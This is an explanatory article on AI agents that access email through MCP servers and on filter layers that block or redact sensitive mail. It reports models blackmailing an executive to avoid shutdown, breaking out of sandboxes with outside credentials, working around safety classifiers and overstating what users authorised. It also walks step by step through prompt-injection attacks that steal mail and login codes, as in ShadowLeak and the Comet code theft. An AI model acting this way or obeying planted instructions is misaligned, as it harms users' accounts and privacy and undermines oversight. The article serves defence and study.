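# Email access for AI agents through MCP servers: why filters and redaction sit between the agent and the mailbox

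## How an AI agent reads a mailbox through an MCP server

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. When the model outputs a request for an action, such as a search, a program around the model performs it and returns the result as text. An agent connected to a mailbox can find an old message, summarise a long thread or prepare a reply. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 so that one set of tools could serve many agents.

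A mailbox contains password resets, bank statements and other people's correspondence, and anyone who knows the address can send text to it. Some developers therefore place a filter layer between the mailbox and the agent. The layer withholds certain messages entirely (blocking) and replaces details such as card numbers in the rest with placeholders (redaction). Many of those details are personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses and identity numbers. The layer may also screen for prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as instructions.

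### Hosts, clients, servers and tool calls

An MCP connection has a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application in which the user types, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Antigravity. It opens a client for each outside system, and each client maintains one connection to an MCP server, which offers the tools. Google's *MCP Reference* defines a tool as "a function or executable capability" for performing an action in the real world. For mail, that means searching, opening a thread or saving a draft. Some servers run on the user's own computer, but Google's Gmail server runs on Google's machines, and the client reaches it over the web.

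When the client connects to the server, it requests a list of the tools, with a description of each and the inputs it takes. The host puts that list into the model's context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. The model can then output a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments for it. Because the model has no connection of its own to the mailbox, the client sends the call to the server, the server runs it, and the host adds the result to the context.

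Some hosts wait for the user's approval before each action, and others let the agent act without it. According to Google Cloud's *AI security and safety*, users who trust the agent too much approve harmful actions without checking them, while an agent that runs alone is vulnerable to prompt injection. Google Cloud also warns that a trusted server can add new tools without notice, which gives the agent an ability nobody approved. This is a practical concern with the Gmail server, which has grown a good deal in its first few months.

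### One request, from question to answer

In its setup guide for the Gmail server, Google suggests a test question: "What did Ariel say in her last email about our marketing plan?" Before the agent can answer, the user must sign in to Google and allow the application to read mail. Google then issues an access token, a string that the client attaches to each call as proof of that consent. The token expires after an hour unless the client renews it.

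The host sends the question to the model together with the tool list, and the model outputs a call to a tool named `search_threads`. That tool accepts only Gmail's search syntax, so the model has to turn the question into a query such as `from:ariel "marketing plan"`. The server checks the token, runs the search and returns the matching threads. It returns up to 20 by default and 50 at most, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*. Each message comes with its sender, recipients, date, subject and a snippet of the text, but not the full body. To get the full body, the model picks the latest thread and outputs a call to `get_thread` with the thread's identifier. The server returns the messages in that thread, and the model writes a sentence or two about what Ariel said.

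By then the context holds, besides the answer, the subject lines and snippets of every matching thread and everything other people wrote in Ariel's thread. A snippet may contain the whole of a short message. A client can request a list without subjects and snippets, but the default includes them. A search call with no query lists every thread outside spam and trash, so how much mail the agent takes in depends partly on how carefully the model writes its queries.

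The body of Ariel's message enters the same context as the user's question, and the model processes both as text, which makes prompt injection possible. Google warns in its setup guide that hidden instructions in an email can let an attacker modify, steal or delete the user's data, and it requires developers to screen the model's inputs and outputs.

The request leaves copies of the mail in new places. If the model runs in the cloud, its provider receives the context each time the model produces an output. In this example the provider receives the search results twice, once before the second tool call and once before the answer, and each later question in the conversation will usually send them again. The host typically stores the conversation, including the tool results, and developers often log tool calls to trace faults. An agent with memory, meaning notes or search indexes kept between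 conversations, may keep Ariel's plan for months.

Google has begun to limit these copies by contract. Its new terms for AI tools allow developers to process data from Workspace, its suite of mail, documents and calendars, only for active tasks that a user has authorised, and require them to delete the data when the user disconnects (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*). Google may also impose a 30-day limit on storing derived material such as memory indexes and embeddings, which are numerical representations of text used to search it by meaning. The terms also prohibit permanent storage of the raw data (Help Net Security, 2026, *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents*). These limits depend on developers deleting copies from machines Google does not run, whereas keeping a message from reaching the agent prevents those copies from being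 made.

### Google's Gmail server and its permissions

Google opened the Gmail server to developers as a preview on 22 April 2026, according to its *Gmail API release notes*. Google listed nine tools, which let an agent search and open threads, create and list drafts, list labels, and add or remove labels on messages and threads. None of the tools could send mail, so an agent's draft stayed in the drafts folder until the user sent it.

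That description is now out of date. Google made the server generally available on 24 November 2026, as it announced in *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), and its current setup guide lists thirty tools, including ones for sending, replying, forwarding, editing drafts, moving mail to the trash and creating mail filters. It is less clear who can use all of them. Two days after the release, Smith found a notice on Google's quota page that sending, replying, forwarding and editing drafts "require partner access and aren't generally available". Google had not explained who qualifies as a partner, though Anthropic was already advertising a Claude connector that sends mail. Where the sending tools work, the server requests the user's confirmation first.

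Scopes limit what these tools can do. A scope is a permission that a mail provider grants to a program through OAuth, the standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. Google told developers to request two scopes for the preview server. `gmail.readonly` lets a program read mail, and `gmail.compose` lets it manage drafts and send mail. The preview server couldn't send mail because it had no tool for sending, even though `gmail.compose` allowed it. The current guide adds `gmail.modify`, for changes such as labelling and trashing, and a settings scope that only the filter-creating tool needs.

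These scopes separate reading from writing but do not restrict access by sender. Gmail has a narrower reading scope, `gmail.metadata`, which Google added in 2016 and which opens headers and labels but no message bodies or attachments. It also applies to the whole mailbox, and it would be useless for the question about Ariel. Google says its Workspace servers inherit the user's permissions, so an agent with `gmail.readonly` can fetch any mail the user can open, including every message from the bank.

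Telling the agent to leave the bank out of its searches does not reliably keep the bank's mail out of the results. Gmail's search syntax allows exclusions, but Gmail finds individual messages that match the query and then returns the entire thread around each one, so threads with excluded mail can still appear. If the user once replied to the bank, a search that excludes mail from the bank's address will match the reply and return the bank's messages with it. The exclusion also works only if the model includes it in every query.

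Google no longer treats a valid token as sufficient. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* quotes Google as saying that it built its older programming interfaces "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent", but agents act faster and with less supervision. For organisations, Google's new servers check each request against classification labels and data loss prevention (DLP) policies, which are company rules that stop marked or recognised data from leaving. Help Net Security reports that a control letting administrators and users keep designated emails away from outside agents is still only planned. Until it arrives, keeping particular emails, such as a bank's, from an agent takes separate software that examines each message after the permission check.

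### Where the filter layer sits

One such program is ryanfren's *AgentCloak*, a small project whose source code and filter rules are on GitHub. The agent uses it like any other MCP server, with seven tools for searching, reading and drafting mail. AgentCloak acts as an ordinary mail program when it connects to the mailbox. It can connect through Gmail's programming interface, a script that runs in the user's own Google account, or IMAP, a long-established protocol for fetching mail from a server. AgentCloak holds the mailbox credentials, and the agent gets only a key to AgentCloak.

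When it connects to Gmail by OAuth, AgentCloak requests the same two scopes as Google's preview server, so it can itself read everything. The narrowing happens afterwards, in six stages:

1. **Folder restriction** blocks any message outside the folders that the user has allowed, if the user has set such a list.
2. **The blocklist** blocks mail from financial institutions, government agencies and security senders, along with any domains and subject lines that the user adds.
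3. **Text cleaning** converts HTML, the formatting code of web pages and most commercial mail, to plain text and strips out invisible and direction-changing characters.
4. **PII redaction** replaces identity numbers, card and account numbers, email addresses and API keys (passwords that programs use) with placeholders.
5. **Injection detection** looks for known patterns of planted instructions and puts a warning in front of the text, without blocking it.
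6. **Attachment filtering** removes the names, types and sizes of attached files.

The blocklist runs before redaction, so a bank statement it catches never reaches the agent, even if redaction would have missed some of the numbers in it. Cleaning also comes before redaction, because the redaction rules look for strings of a certain shape, and a stray formatting tag in the middle of a card number would break up the string.

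With AgentCloak in place, the agent handles the question about Ariel by calling AgentCloak's search tool. AgentCloak fetches the matches with its own credentials and, under the default settings, removes blocked messages and reports the number removed to the agent. The agent sees Ariel's name but not her address. If her message contains an account number in a format that the rules recognise, the agent receives a placeholder instead and can still summarise the rest.

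Google's new rules may force this arrangement to change. From 1 February 2027, AI agents must access Workspace through Google's own MCP servers or its command-line tool, and Smith points out that the terms explicitly include a "proxy" among the access points they cover. AgentCloak's current Gmail routes bypass those servers, so they probably break the rule. The filter layer could still sit between the agent and Google's server, acting as a server to the agent and a client to Google. The six stages would stay the same, but the developer would have only the data that Google's tools return.

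### Measuring a filter

A filter can let sensitive messages through or withhold harmless ones. Recall and precision measure these errors. Suppose a mailbox contains 20 sensitive messages, and a filter withholds 25 messages, 18 of which are sensitive. Recall is the share of sensitive messages that the filter withholds, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of withheld messages that are sensitive, here 18 of 25, or 72%. Two sensitive messages reach the agent, and the agent can't help the user with seven harmless ones.

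A single accuracy score would hide most of this. The filter in the example classifies 191 of the 200 messages correctly (95.5%), but a filter that withheld nothing would score 90%.

Precision also depends on the share of messages in the mailbox that are sensitive. In a larger mailbox, with 2,000 messages and the same 20 sensitive ones, a filter with the same error rates still catches 18 of the 20, so recall stays at 90%. But it wrongly withheld 7 of 180 harmless messages in the first mailbox, and at that rate it wrongly withholds 77 of the 1,980 in the second. Precision falls from 72% to 19%. The same arithmetic applies to redaction, where the items are details instead of messages, and to screening for planted instructions. Precision drops most in screening because very few ordinary emails contain planted instructions, so a detector that seldom errs on a given message can still raise mostly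 false alarms.

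## Why an agent should not see the whole mailbox

A filter that withholds harmless mail makes the agent less useful, so it needs a good justification, and there are three possible ones. First, strangers can write to a mailbox, and an agent that reads their text alongside private mail may send them the private mail. Second, a mailbox is a way into the user's other accounts, because many services send login codes and password resets there. Third, an agent can do harm with what it reads even when nobody is attacking it.

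### Anyone can write to an inbox

The best-known version of the first argument comes from Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he warned that an attacker can steal data through any agent that can access private data, is exposed to text the attacker controls, and can communicate with the outside world. He explains that a language model cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its origin, so it may act on one from a stranger's email. The model can also respond differently to the same text at different times, so a developer who tells it to ignore instructions in emails cannot know how often that will work.

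A tool that only reads mail already meets two of the three conditions, because the inbox is private and anyone who knows the address can put text in it. A tool for sending mail meets the third by giving the agent a way to send data out. So does a tool that loads web pages or images, since the request itself can carry information to whoever runs the site. Google's preview server had no tool for sending, but a user who connected a web-browsing server to the same agent would still have given it a way to send data out. Willison blames MCP for part of this problem, because it encourages users to combine tools from different makers, and no single maker can secure the combination.

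Data can leak even through email that an agent sends only to its own user. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* on his blog, Willison describes such a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email its user without approval, and when the user opened such a message, it could leak download links for the user's files to an attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check should validate them. In Meta's example, a spam message tells an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot to collect private mail and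 forward it. Meta lists several ways to prevent this. Email-Bot could read mail only from trusted senders, have no access to real private data, or send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

An email assistant needs access to private data, and one that reads only trusted senders can't help with a new client or an unknown job applicant. Most mail agents will therefore read everything and rely on controlling what goes out, often by asking the user for approval. But users may approve requests they should refuse. Willison reports that in a study Anthropic published in August 2026, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid developers refused the one request to run a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. An email about to go to a stranger may be easier to notice than a bad command in a long coding session, but Meta also lists users confirming requests blindly as a way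 its rule can fail.

A filter doesn't remove any of the three properties, because a mailbox without the bank's messages is still private and strangers can still write to it. Under a strict reading of the Rule of Two, filtering therefore doesn't help an agent comply. Willison is also "deeply suspicious" of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three conditions to remove. The first argument therefore supports limits on sending and web access before it supports a filter.

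If a bank statement never enters the agent's context, no planted instruction can make that agent reveal it, however good the attack is and even if the agent can still send data out. Blocking messages therefore limits the loss even when an injection detector, which tries to prevent it, fails to recognise the attack.

### Attacks on working email agents

Security researchers have demonstrated the complete chain in deployed products. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract data without any action by the user (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). One email was enough to start the attack. Copilot would read it later, while answering an unrelated question from the user, and pass on internal material. The security firm Aim Security disclosed the flaw in June 2025, by which time Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers and knew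 of no affected customers.

ShadowLeak, an attack that the security firm Radware published in September 2025, is closer to the arrangement with Ariel's email. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when the agent was connected to a user's Gmail account. When the user asked the agent to research their mail, it followed instructions planted in one message and sent personal details from other messages to an address the researchers controlled. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or company network could not detect the transfer. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability before Radware published the attack.

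Both cases are demonstrations by researchers, and neither shows that criminals stole mail this way. Each also covers only one product at one point in time. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common the weakness is. They assumed an attacker who knows only the victim's email address and can send the victim a message, but can't access or alter the victim's device, password, agent or instructions.

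The controlled part of the study used four software frameworks for building agents, among them LangChain and LlamaIndex, and six language models. Wu and colleagues set the attack four goals:

- to send private mail to the attacker
- to send phishing mail to the victim's contacts
- to make the agent give the user a false answer
- to clutter the mailbox with drafts or delete messages

Each combination of goal and model had 20 trials, with five different attack emails on each of the four frameworks, for a total of 480. A trial counted as a success only if the result was visible from outside, for example when the private message arrived in the attacker's test account.

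The study's new attack, designed for email agents, succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.54%). Four older attack templates, which try to override the user's request, succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13%. This often-quoted gap slightly overstates the new attack's advantage, because the study also tested stronger attacks. Emails that a language model wrote freely succeeded in 14.38% of trials, or 22.50% when the model wrote as a mail administrator. Three methods that automatically refine an attack before sending it succeeded in 5% to 33.13%. The new attack still worked more than twice as often as the best of these. It was most successful at producing false answers (79.17%) and stealing private mail (76.67%).

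Wu and colleagues then tested 63 working email applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This time every attack tried to steal a made-up private message, and they counted the attempts until the first success on each application. Every application eventually failed with every model. The attack needed an average of 1.84 attempts on Gmail, and 1.89 across ten mail services using only GPT-5.2.

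| Model | Success in controlled trials | Average attempts before the first success, 63 applications on Gmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5% | 2.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 2.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 1.92 |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.75% | 1.57 |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.5% | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% | 1.41 |

The choice of model made only a small difference, with an attacker needing about one more email against the most resistant model than against the least resistant. Of the 127 attacks that failed in the controlled trials, 48 failed because the model disbelieved or ignored the planted text and 16 because it refused outright. Another 12 stopped when the agent asked for confirmation or further authorisation. Most of the rest failed without the model resisting them, because the agent carried out only part of the attack, called the wrong tool or lacked a permission.

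These applications are mostly smaller projects, so the result may not apply to Google's or Anthropic's own products, but people do connect this sort of software to a mailbox through a community MCP server. In 57 of the 63, the agent acts without asking the user to confirm each step. Wu and colleagues reported the problem to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged it. The researchers withheld identifying details because the vulnerabilities were still open when they published. Most of the defences they tried barely reduced the attacks' success rate, but one built specifically for email stopped every attack.

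### Will better models solve it?

One objection is that those six models are old by now. Developers train each new generation to ignore planted instructions, so a filter that also blocks harmless mail could be protecting against a weakness that newer models no longer have. The figures strongly support this objection.

In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was the widely available model most resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its results on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Ten months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported rates of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen on a newer benchmark, which Gray Swan built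 with the British and American government institutes for AI safety testing. This benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, covering coding, the operation of a computer's screen and mouse, and the use of tools. In tool use, the closest match to an agent that reads mail over MCP, no attack succeeded within fifteen attempts. Anthropic ran the model without its special safeguards against prompt injection, so the product should be more resistant.

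Willison describes another strong result, in which Trajectory Labs, a firm commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attack attempts on three recent Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent ran in a mode where a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions, and no attempt succeeded. Willison, who has predicted a disaster from this kind of attack, wrote that he would love to believe the problem is solved but wanted more independent confirmation. He also described one attack that he thought no such mode could stop. Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, if the attempts were independent of each other.

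Other tests of current models are less reassuring. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Sol, as Cross reports them, show 99.99% resistance to planted instructions that arrive directly in the conversation but 97.13% to those in outside content, such as email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap in the previous generation. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, with margins of error between two and four percentage points. PromptArmor sells security services and has a commercial interest in reporting high rates, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between its result for Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's for Fable 5.1.

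Gray Swan collects its attacks from public competitions in which people try to break particular models. Anthropic notes that a model does worse on the benchmark if it was a target in those competitions, because contestants tailor their attacks to it, so the company reports only on models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fair, but the score then measures how well a model withstands attacks written for other models. An attacker who wants the mail of Claude users will tailor attacks to Claude. Trials by Wu and colleagues show that tailoring can make a large difference. Six models withstood more than nine in ten of the template attacks but failed against most of the attacks written with email agents in mind.

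Anthropic points out in the system card that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent on which it works. If it works on one agent in a thousand, the average rate for a single attempt against Fable 5.1, then sending it to 100,000 users of that model would compromise about 100 of their agents, and sending the mail costs almost nothing. The calculation is rough because the average combines attacks that nearly always fail with a few that often work, but it shows why a failure rate that would be excellent in a spelling checker is too high for a security measure.

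Not every agent runs on one of the best models. Gray Swan now publishes test results for each new model in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. They compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, 94.3% of the time. An MCP server accepts calls from any of these models, and the person who writes a mail filter cannot choose which one will read the mail it lets through. A user who runs a downloadable model at home for privacy may have picked one of the least resistant.

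Anthropic and OpenAI do not rely only on their models to resist prompt injection. Anthropic inspects tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. OpenAI has added a Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT, which restricts outgoing requests so that stolen data has fewer ways to leave. Willison takes its existence as a sign that the default settings are not robust against a determined attacker. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes one of OpenAI's own tests of its browser agent, in which an automated attacker planted an email in an inbox and the agent followed the instructions in it during a routine task. Lang (2026) reports that OpenAI has come to think of prompt injection much as companies think of social engineering, the deception of employees. That comparison seems right, and it suggests limiting what an agent can read, just as a bank trains its clerks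 to recognise fraud and also limits which accounts each clerk can open.

Still, for someone who uses one of the most resistant models and has connected only a mail server, the chance that any given email hijacks the agent is now small, and far smaller than in 2025. If hijacking were the only reason for a filter, such a user might reasonably do without one. How much the remaining risk matters depends on what an attacker gains from a rare success, and a mailbox contains more than correspondence.

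### A mailbox opens other accounts

In July 2025 two employees of Brave, a company that makes a web browser, were examining Comet, a rival browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has a built-in assistant that can open pages and click on things for the user. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe what happened when a user visited a page on the discussion site Reddit where someone had planted a comment, and clicked the button for a summary:

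1. The assistant opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It began a login with that address, and Perplexity emailed a one-time code to the user.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted the address and the code on Reddit, as a reply to the planted comment.

Anyone who read the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account. The user had done nothing after the first click.

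The attack went through a browser rather than MCP. Comet used pages where the user was already logged in, so it needed no mailbox access token or mail tools, and a filter layer like AgentCloak would not have been in its path. The Gmail step could also be done by an agent on MCP, which would need fewer abilities because the attacker can start the login from any computer. Many login pages require only an email address before they send a code. The agent would then have to find one recent message and get its six-digit code to the attacker.

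Perplexity responded within two days, but its first fix was incomplete. A second seemed to work on 13 August, and Brave published on 20 August, but Brave then found in further testing that the flaw was only partly fixed. Brave competes with Perplexity and was building its own assistant, Leo, so it had reason to publicise the flaw, though the timeline suggests that it gave Perplexity a fair chance to fix it. Brave recommended clearly separating the user's instructions from the contents of web pages. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, a blog post about Brave's article, replied that nobody had yet shown a convincing way to do this inside a language model. His objection does not apply to another of Brave's suggestions, in which Chaikin and Sahib asked whether a browser needs the power to open a person's email to summarise a Reddit discussion.

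How useful a stolen code is to an attacker depends on how many services accept control of a mailbox as proof of identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) forbids the use of email for out-of-band authentication (sending a secret over a separate channel to confirm a login) in the current edition of its authentication guideline, SP 800-63B-4. NIST's reasons are that a mailbox may be accessible with only a password, and that mail can be misdirected or intercepted in transit. The same guideline still allows a service to send an account recovery code to an email address it has already validated. NIST writes the guideline for US federal agencies. Commercial sites are free to accept emailed login codes, and many do, including Perplexity at the time of Brave's test.

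An agent with permission to read mail is one more reader of that channel, so NIST's objection applies to it fairly strongly. The most dangerous messages in a user's mailbox may be the most mundane, such as login codes. A login code contains no information about its recipient, so a filter that looks only for private information would let it through.

Time limits weaken this argument somewhat. Many codes expire within minutes, so an agent that reads mail only when its user asks a question will usually see them too late to help a thief. That protection disappears if the agent checks the inbox on a schedule, and password-reset links often stay valid for longer. Users who log in with passkeys or an authenticator app also have less to lose, unless the service falls back on email when they lose their phone. Withholding these messages causes little inconvenience. Hardly anyone needs an AI summary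 of a login code, although some people want an agent to sign up for services for them, which requires reading the code.

Better models make successful attacks rarer, but when one succeeds, the user can still lose the accounts that can be accessed through the mailbox.

### Harm without an attacker

Even if models became perfect at ignoring planted instructions, an agent could still misread a request, send accurate information to the wrong person, or use something it found in the mail for a purpose the user never intended. Meta says its Rule of Two does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or against excessive privileges.

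The best-known experiment on this point is *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 Anthropic study of 16 language models from several developers. In its main scenario, a model with a harmless business goal managed a fictional company's email and could send messages by itself. It could learn from the mail that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Many of the models then wrote to the executive and threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Direct instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

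Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to reach its goal, and the company said it knew of no such case in real use. It has since reported that Claude models released from autumn 2025 onwards almost never resort to blackmail in this test. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary mail assistant will do, but it clearly shows how an agent can use a secret it finds in a mailbox. The model could make the threat only because it had read about the affair in messages unrelated to its work.

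Existing filters would also struggle with this case. Gossip between colleagues matches none of AgentCloak's standard rules for blocking or redaction, so the model in Anthropic's scenario would have received it intact.

A more ordinary worry is that people email each other passwords and access keys, and an agent that finds one may use it to get past an obstacle. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of similar behavior in its models. The tests covered more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, and most tasks could only be solved by breaking out of it. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5.1, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, the newest model.

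The improvement is large, and the test is stricter than everyday use, where an agent that reads mail seldom faces a task it can complete only by breaking the rules. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also describes rare cases, in under 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored inside the company, where the model worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases and had no goal of its own, but an agent that overstates its authority in order to be helpful can still send the wrong file to the wrong person.

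A restriction on one tool may also fail if the agent has another. Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with a built-in agent, blocks the agent by default from opening certain files where developers keep passwords. In a PromptArmor demonstration that Willison describes, a planted instruction told the agent to read one of these files. After being blocked twice, the agent came up with its own workaround and tried to read the file with a general command. If an agent holds the credentials for a mailbox, a rule in its instructions or in one of its tools is similarly weak protection. AgentCloak avoids this by holding the credentials itself, so the agent can't use them to fetch a blocked message another way. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies about credentials much as Google warns about access tokens.

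The last kind of harm can occur without any mistake. Most of the personal data in a mailbox concerns other people, such as a colleague who mentions an illness, an applicant who attaches a CV, or a relative who writes about a divorce. These people wrote to the user and have no say in whether a model provider also receives their words.

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that personal data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing, a principle called data minimisation. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, so it mostly does not cover a private person who asks an agent about family mail, though it does cover the companies that supply the service. An employer who connects an agent to the staff's mailboxes is fully covered, and Article 25 requires such an employer to build data minimisation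 into the system by default. An employer breaks these rules if the agent routinely processes mail it does not need, even if no attack occurs.

Under this principle, the mail an agent needs to see depends on its purpose. The principle neither forbids giving an agent access to mail nor prescribes a blocklist. A company could say that its agent exists to find anything an employee might ask about, which would make nearly every message relevant. A regulator may find so broad a purpose hard to accept, since the GDPR also requires purposes to be specific. The narrower the task, the stronger the case for withholding other mail. In the example of Ariel and the marketing plan, the agent needed one message but also received snippets from every other matching thread. A list of blocked senders would remove the bank's messages from those results but not the colleagues' messages. To follow the principle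 fully, a filter would have to take the user's request into account, but AgentCloak applies its rules in the same way to every request.

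## Withholding whole messages: security, financial and other sensitive mail

AgentCloak's blocklist can block a message based on its folder, sender or subject line, but not its body. Such rules are fast and predictable, and users can change them without knowing machine learning. However, many sensitive messages have an ordinary sender and subject line, so the rules can miss them.

### AgentCloak's default rules

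AgentCloak applies the folder restriction first. The list of allowed folders is empty by default, which allows every folder. If the user lists any folders, AgentCloak allows only those and hides the names of the others from the agent. The remaining messages go through the blocklist, which ryanfren divides into three categories, each with its own switch.

| Switch | What it matches | Published examples |
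|---|---|---|
| Security email | 34 subject patterns | password resets, login codes, verification emails, login alerts |
| Financial email | more than 40 sender domains and 24 subject patterns | Chase, PayPal, Venmo and Coinbase; bank statements, payment confirmations, tax documents |
| Sensitive senders | 13 sender patterns | addresses beginning `security@`, `fraud@` or `alerts@`; any `.gov` address |

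All three switches are on by default, and one match blocks a message. The domains and subject keywords that users add apply even when the switches are off. The settings are in a web dashboard that the agent cannot open.

The categories overlap. A user can turn off financial blocking so the agent can sort receipts, but a bank's fraud warnings will usually still be blocked because they match a sender pattern such as `alerts@`. Any large dollar amounts in the receipts will be masked unless the user turns off masking too.

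The switches are also coarse. One switch controls all 34 security patterns, so a user can't let the agent see login alerts while still blocking reset links. Custom rules can add blocks but not exceptions, so the only way around this is to turn the category off and re-enter by hand the patterns the user still wants to block.

### Why not redact these messages instead?

Redaction works when a message is still useful without the hidden detail, as Ariel's email would be with an account number masked. A password-reset email contains little besides its link, and a login email without its code shows only that someone tried to log in.

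Redaction also has an extra way to fail, because the filter must find the exact string to mask, a step that blocking the whole message avoids. *Extract an OTP or 2FA code from an agent inbox*, a guide from Nylas, which sells email tools to developers, notes that most codes are four to eight digits long, but some banks and business services change the format from one session to the next and may include letters. The guide's method tries a few patterns first and passes the message to a language model if they fail.

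The argument for withholding whole messages is weaker for financial mail because people want help with invoices and expenses. Users therefore have more reason to turn off financial blocking than any other category. But a bank statement with its account number masked still shows what the user bought, where and when, and redaction that looks for number formats can't catch those details.

Google has made a similar choice for text messages on phones. According to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, most apps built for Android 17 cannot read a text containing a one-time code until three hours after it arrives. Android Authority reported that Android 15 had already restricted notifications with login codes to trusted apps. Kosmala (2025), whose automatic-reply app is limited by the Android 15 change, wrote in *Sensitive notification content hidden from AutoResponder since Android 15 (fixable)*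 that Android's method of recognising such notifications is not completely reliable.

Android's three-hour delay is a good idea for codes. Nylas puts the usual lifetime of a code at 5 to 15 minutes, so the code is almost certainly useless by the time an app can read the text message. The same delay would be too short for many reset links. AgentCloak's published rules block messages regardless of age, so they block a code that expired last year as well as one that arrived a minute ago.

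### Ten invented messages

A small test shows where rules of this kind succeed and fail. It uses a simplified rule set:

- **Domains:** the four financial companies named in the table above.
- **Senders:** `security@`, `fraud@`, `alerts@` and `.gov`.
- **Financial subjects:** any subject with "statement", "payment" or "tax document".
- **Security subjects:** any subject with "reset your password", or a match for the pattern that Nylas publishes for finding code emails, which covers "code", "verif", "one-time" and "passcode".

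AgentCloak's own lists are longer, and its result for any one message could differ.

| Sender | Subject | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large online shop | Reset your password | Reset link | Blocked, correctly |
| A video service | Your verification code is 482913 | Login code | Blocked, correctly |
| Chase | Your October statement is ready | Account statement | Blocked, correctly |
| `alerts@` a small credit union | Did you make this purchase? | Fraud warning | Blocked, correctly |
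| A pottery studio's booking site | Locked out? Let's get you back in | Reset link | Missed |
| The user's mother | Here it is, be quick | Forwarded login code | Missed |
| A German savings bank | Ihr Kontoauszug für Oktober | Account statement | Missed |
| Chase | Five tips for first-time buyers | Newsletter | False alarm |
| A colleague | Dress code for Friday | Party details | False alarm |
| Ariel | Marketing plan, second draft | Work discussion | Passed, correctly |

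The rules block six messages, four of which are sensitive, a precision of 67%. The test contains seven sensitive messages, so recall is 57%. These figures do not estimate how well AgentCloak works in a real mailbox, because the test includes several messages chosen to defeat the rules.

Some of the misses are easy to fix. The German bank's statement gets through because its domain isn't on the list and its subject is in German. The user can add both the domain and the German word. Adding one's own banks takes a few minutes and is probably the most useful change a user can make to such a filter. The French subject "Votre code de vérification" would match only because French and English share the word "code".

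The forwarded code is harder to catch because the user's mother is the sender and she wrote her own subject line. If she had kept the original subject, the word "code" would have matched. A reply to a bank that quotes the bank's message is also harder to catch, because it comes from a person and not from the bank's domain.

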